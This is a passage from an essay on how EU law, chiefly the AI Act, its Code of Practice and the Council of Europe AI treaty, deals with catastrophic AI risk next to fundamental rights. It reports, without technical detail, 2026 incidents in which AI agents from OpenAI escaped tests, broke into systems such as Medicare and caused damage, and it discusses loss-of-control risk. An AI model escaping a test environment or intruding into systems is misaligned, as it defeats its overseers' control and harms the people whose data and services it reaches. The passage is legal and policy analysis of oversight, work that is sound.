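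Above the minimum, the judges let parliament set priorities. Even the constitutional duty to act on climate change has no absolute priority, though it gains weight as warming gets worse. Suppose a government's software will wrongly refuse 10,000 people their benefits this year, and the government must also decide how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe. On the expected-value view, the refusals matter very little compared with eight million deaths. Under the German approach, each of the 10,000 has a right to a lawful decision, and the state may not dismiss their losses as too small to matter. The state must also take adequate action against the catastrophe. An ethics of dignity does not determine whether the next million euros should go to appeals or to inspectors.

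## What happened when rights-based law took up catastrophic AI risk?

An ethics of dignity leaves parliaments to choose the laws that protect people from an AI catastrophe. The European Union chose the AI Act, which it adopted in 2024. The Act's stated aims include a high level of protection for health, safety and the fundamental rights in the Charter, and it has separate rules for AI models that could do harm on a very large scale. In *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, Smuha, who coordinated the High-Level Expert Group on AI, points out that most regulators have responded to AI with ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, whereas the EU chose binding rules.

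### What counts as systemic risk

Most of the Act regulates particular uses of AI. This part includes the rules for high-risk systems, among them Article 14 on human oversight. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which companies can adapt to many tasks, and imposes extra duties on providers of models that carry "systemic risk".

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, reproduces the definition. A risk is systemic if it meets three conditions:

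1. It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
3. It can spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

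Read literally, the second condition makes human extinction relevant because of its impact on the market. This oddity comes from the Act's legal basis, Articles 16 and 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which concern data protection and the internal market (European Union, 2024). The EU has no general power to pass laws on fundamental rights, so legislators who wanted to protect people from AI had to do so mainly by regulating a market.

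Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition. A computer doing a million billion of these every second would need about 317 years to reach that number. The threshold is under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. The threshold doesn't measure effects on rights, so it can cover a model that has never harmed anyone and exclude a small program that wrongly stops thousands of people's benefits.

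Article 55 of the *EU AI Act* requires providers of these models to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that enforces these rules) and protect their models against theft and attack. The risks they must assess include any that stem from a model's development. That wording became important in 2026, when agents caused damage during tests.

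### The risks in recital 110

The recitals of the EU AI Act are numbered paragraphs in which legislators explain the law. They impose no duties of their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles. The recital on systemic risk, published in the European Commission's *Recital 110*, plainly includes catastrophe. It lists models that make it easier to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, models that find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It also lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same sentence covers discrimination, disinformation, loss of privacy and threats to human rights.

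The last risk the recital lists is that one event sets off a chain reaction that seriously damages a whole city, community or field of activity. Losing a city would be a catastrophe, but far short of the end of humanity. The list is not exhaustive, so existential risk could still count, but the legislators did not name it.

They attribute this part of the list to "international approaches". The phrase about control comes from the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a summit on AI safety in Britain in November 2023. Most of the rest, including the self-copying models and the city, closely follows a code of conduct that the G7 countries had published a few days earlier. The EU's most explicit legal statement about loss of control therefore came from diplomacy over advanced AI rather than from the Charter or an ethics council's opinion.

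### How the rules got into the Act

The Commission's original April 2021 proposal for the Act had no rules for general-purpose models. It classified AI by intended purpose, and these models have no specific intended purpose. The Future of Life Institute campaigned early for the Act to cover them. Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's founders, had served on the High-Level Expert Group.

In December 2022, national governments agreed to extend some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems, but left the details to a later act. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few days earlier, which made such systems hard to treat as a side issue.

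The European Parliament's position on the AI Act, adopted in June 2023, would have required developers of "foundation models" to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. This was the closest the legislative process came to fully integrating catastrophic risk into rights-based law. The same duty would have covered the risk that a model is biased and the risk that it helps someone build a biological weapon. The duty would have been based on a list of things worth protecting, with no special category for the most capable models.

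In autumn 2023 the negotiators moved towards separate tiers of duties for AI models. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules and proposed in November that companies regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, both promising AI companies, stood to gain from this. The December compromise kept binding rules but limited the heaviest duties to models with systemic risk, and left much of the detail to a code of practice.

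No ethics body seems to have pushed for these duties. The German Ethics Council published its opinion midway through the negotiations, but it had based its recommendations on everyday uses of AI. The 2019 ethics guidelines did influence the Act. Recital 27 restates their seven requirements, and the rules on oversight, transparency and data for high-risk systems follow them quite closely. But the guidelines had reduced loss of control to a footnote, so they offered little to anyone drafting rules for the most capable models.

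### Fundamental rights in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can comply with Article 55. Following the Code is voluntary, but under Article 55 a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission that it has another adequate way to comply. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety and security chapter call themselves "independent AI experts" in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

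Signatories to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* must always analyse at least four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The Code made analysis of loss of control compulsory six years after the expert group cut its long-term section.

Fundamental rights fall under a separate requirement. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that for each major decision, such as releasing a model or starting a large training run, signatories must also list other possible systemic risks, looking at public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and the well-being of society. (ALLAI is a Dutch organisation co-founded by Virginia Dignum, who reportedly threatened to leave the expert group over the long-term section.) A provider must therefore always ask whether its model could help someone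 build a biological weapon, but it has to analyse discrimination in depth only if it first decides that discrimination is a systemic risk.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (CDT, 2025) objected that the drafters had moved discrimination and privacy to an optional list of risks. In a joint letter, CDT and other civil-society groups (2025) complained that the draft included fundamental rights only "on an informational basis". The final version improves on this by requiring providers to consider rights, but providers still make the first judgement about whether a threat to rights is systemic.

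CDT blamed a narrow reading of the Act that counts a risk only if high-impact capabilities cause it. Discrimination would fall outside that reading because weak models discriminate too. In looking for dangers specific to the most powerful models, the Code's drafters nearly left out everyday injustice. The German Ethics Council's opinion, by contrast, left out catastrophe because the council looked for themes common to four everyday fields.

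The Code's standard of care is close to the one the German Constitutional Court set for nuclear reactors in *Kalkar*. In the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that they will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. They also commit to a framework for ensuring that systemic risks are "acceptable" (text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). But a public authority decided whether the Kalkar reactor was safe enough for a construction permit, while an AI provider drafts its own criteria for acceptable risk and the AI Office reviews them. A provider could make its criteria too lax, a problem Hans Jonas's rule also ran into.

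The reporting deadlines leave providers less discretion. According to *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, signatories must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. OpenAI took about four weeks to report the Medicare intrusion to Australia.

### What the Commission did with its powers

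On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). The Commission's summary of the large-scale harms that providers must address lists the Code's four specified risks and, as a fifth item, threats to fundamental rights (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

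The AI Office then sent its first formal requests for information, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set, on security, external evaluation and monitoring, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

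The Commission spoke more sharply after the attacks by OpenAI's agents became public. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying on 11 September that providers should "get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". On 14 October the commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, told a conference in Dublin that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" (Euronews, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). The EGE had said much the same in 2018, but Virkkunen was talking about systems that had escaped a test.

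In June 2026 the Commission also appointed an advisory Scientific Panel of 60 experts in frontier AI, technical auditing and the effects of AI on society, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel's chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The Commission says the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor models, and recursive self-improvement. Dorothea Winter had dismissed recursive self-improvement as a distraction four months earlier.

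Virkkunen's staff sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. The staff asked how many incidents had happened, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Virkkunen admitted in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and said the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

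Up to late November, the Commission was known only to have asked questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three safety organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow up on these requests, if necessary with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The AI Office may not have the staff for much of this. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, and a later agency report puts the Office's total staff at about 125.

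#### Whether the Act covers tests

Lawyers and politicians also disagree about whether the Act, which exempts research and testing, applied to the incidents. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, said the current rules therefore left Europeans "unprotected", according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans*. Regnier replied that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a provider's loss of control affects the internal market. A Commission official gave a narrower account in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying the rules do not apply during tests but do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

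The Commission can cite the duty in Article 55, which covers systemic risks that stem from development. That duty would mean little if a company could ignore every danger until release. The Commission's critics can answer that the exemption is explicit and that Article 55 imposes duties only on providers of models the Act already covers. A court may have to decide which reading is right.

On the official's reading, the law would apply too late to a system that escaped for good, because the breach would begin only when nobody could do anything about it. The EGE's principle of human control and the German duty to protect both apply before a system escapes. The Code partly fixes the timing problem, because its signatories must also consider systemic risk before large training runs.

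### A treaty about rights alone

The Council of Europe, which has 46 member states and is separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. The treaty is meant to ensure that the development and use of AI are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and Article 7 requires states to respect human dignity and individual autonomy. Because the treaty has no market to regulate, it gives some idea of what a rights-based instrument looks like without product-safety law.

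Article 16 requires states to adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must account for how severe and how probable the effects are and should, where appropriate, provide for testing a system before its first use. A state must also consider whether to impose a moratorium or ban on uses it finds incompatible with human rights.

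The treaty is broad enough to cover a catastrophe, since an AI system that could kill a million people severely threatens the right to life. But it does not mention loss of control or weapons of mass destruction, and it has no fines or special rules for the most capable models. States may choose how to deal with risks from private companies, which build nearly all the models that cause concern, and the treaty does not cover matters of national defence.

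The treaty goes further than the AI Act on testing, however. Like the Act, it exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, but not if the tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Because possible interference is enough, the treaty could apply before any agent had escaped. Tests of an agent that might break into a hospital's records would easily meet this condition, but it is less clear that tests of one that might break into a software company would.

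The negotiators finished the treaty after the Bletchley summit, and several of the governments involved had signed the declaration there, so they can hardly have overlooked catastrophic risk. The Council of Europe's mandate is a simpler explanation for why the text leaves it out. A treaty about rights describes the harms it is meant to prevent as violations of rights, whatever causes them. On the three levels of inclusion, the treaty's principles cover catastrophic risk, but it doesn't name the risk and none of its rules seems to exist because of it.

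### Absorbed by rights, or added beside them

The AI Act can be read as a case of rights-based thinking absorbing catastrophic risk. Its definition of systemic risk includes fundamental rights alongside public safety, and recital 110 lists self-copying models and discrimination in the same sentence. The dispute over the Code also supports this reading, since CDT and its allies asked for rights to have an equal place in the assessment and did not ask for loss of control to be removed. Laura Lázaro Cabrera, a deputy director of CDT's European branch, now co-chairs the forum that advises the Commission on the Act, where members have discussed AI agents as a possible topic, according to Uuk.

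The other reading is that legislators added catastrophic risk to a product-safety law that happened to protect rights as well. This fits the details of the law better, because the systemic-risk duties depend on a model's capabilities and don't require proof that it has infringed a right. Even if the definition of systemic risk left out "fundamental rights", its references to public safety and security would still require providers to assess weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

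The two parts of the law also treat the people they protect differently. Anyone can use a complaints tool to report a suspected breach of the rules for AI systems under the AI Office's authority, but the tool doesn't cover the duties of model providers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Insiders can report a model provider anonymously, and companies that build on a model can lodge a complaint. Someone outside both groups who fears that a model will escape has neither option. The German Ethics Council holds that a responsible party answers to the people its conduct affects, but the law gives most people affected by model providers no formal way to demand an answer.

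The penalties follow the same pattern. On 2 December 2026 the EU banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, a clear case of treating a person as an object. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to 7% of turnover, more than twice the maximum for neglecting a systemic risk. Legislators can forbid an act that is always wrong, but they did not want to forbid powerful models, which are useful, so they asked providers to keep the risk acceptable. Someone who counts expected deaths might want the larger fine to apply to neglecting systemic risk.

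The second reading still needs correcting, because the rest of the Act is not based on rights alone either. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* treats the protection of fundamental rights as a "risk metric", which providers and authorities assess by degree, as they would the chance that a machine injures its operator. The Commission had already fitted rights into a product-safety framework in its 2021 proposal. Catastrophic risk entered the same framework two years later by a different route.

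The EU could therefore regulate catastrophic risk without agreeing on how dignity relates to the survival of humanity. Few people involved seem to have thought that protecting rights was a reason to leave catastrophe out, which counts heavily against the strong form of the exclusion claim. The law gives less support to the idea that concern for dignity led to the systemic-risk rules, since the campaigners, the summit texts and the alarm over ChatGPT explain them well enough. Those rules were in force by December 2026, while most of the duties for high-risk systems, including assessing their effects on fundamental rights, were not due until December 2027.
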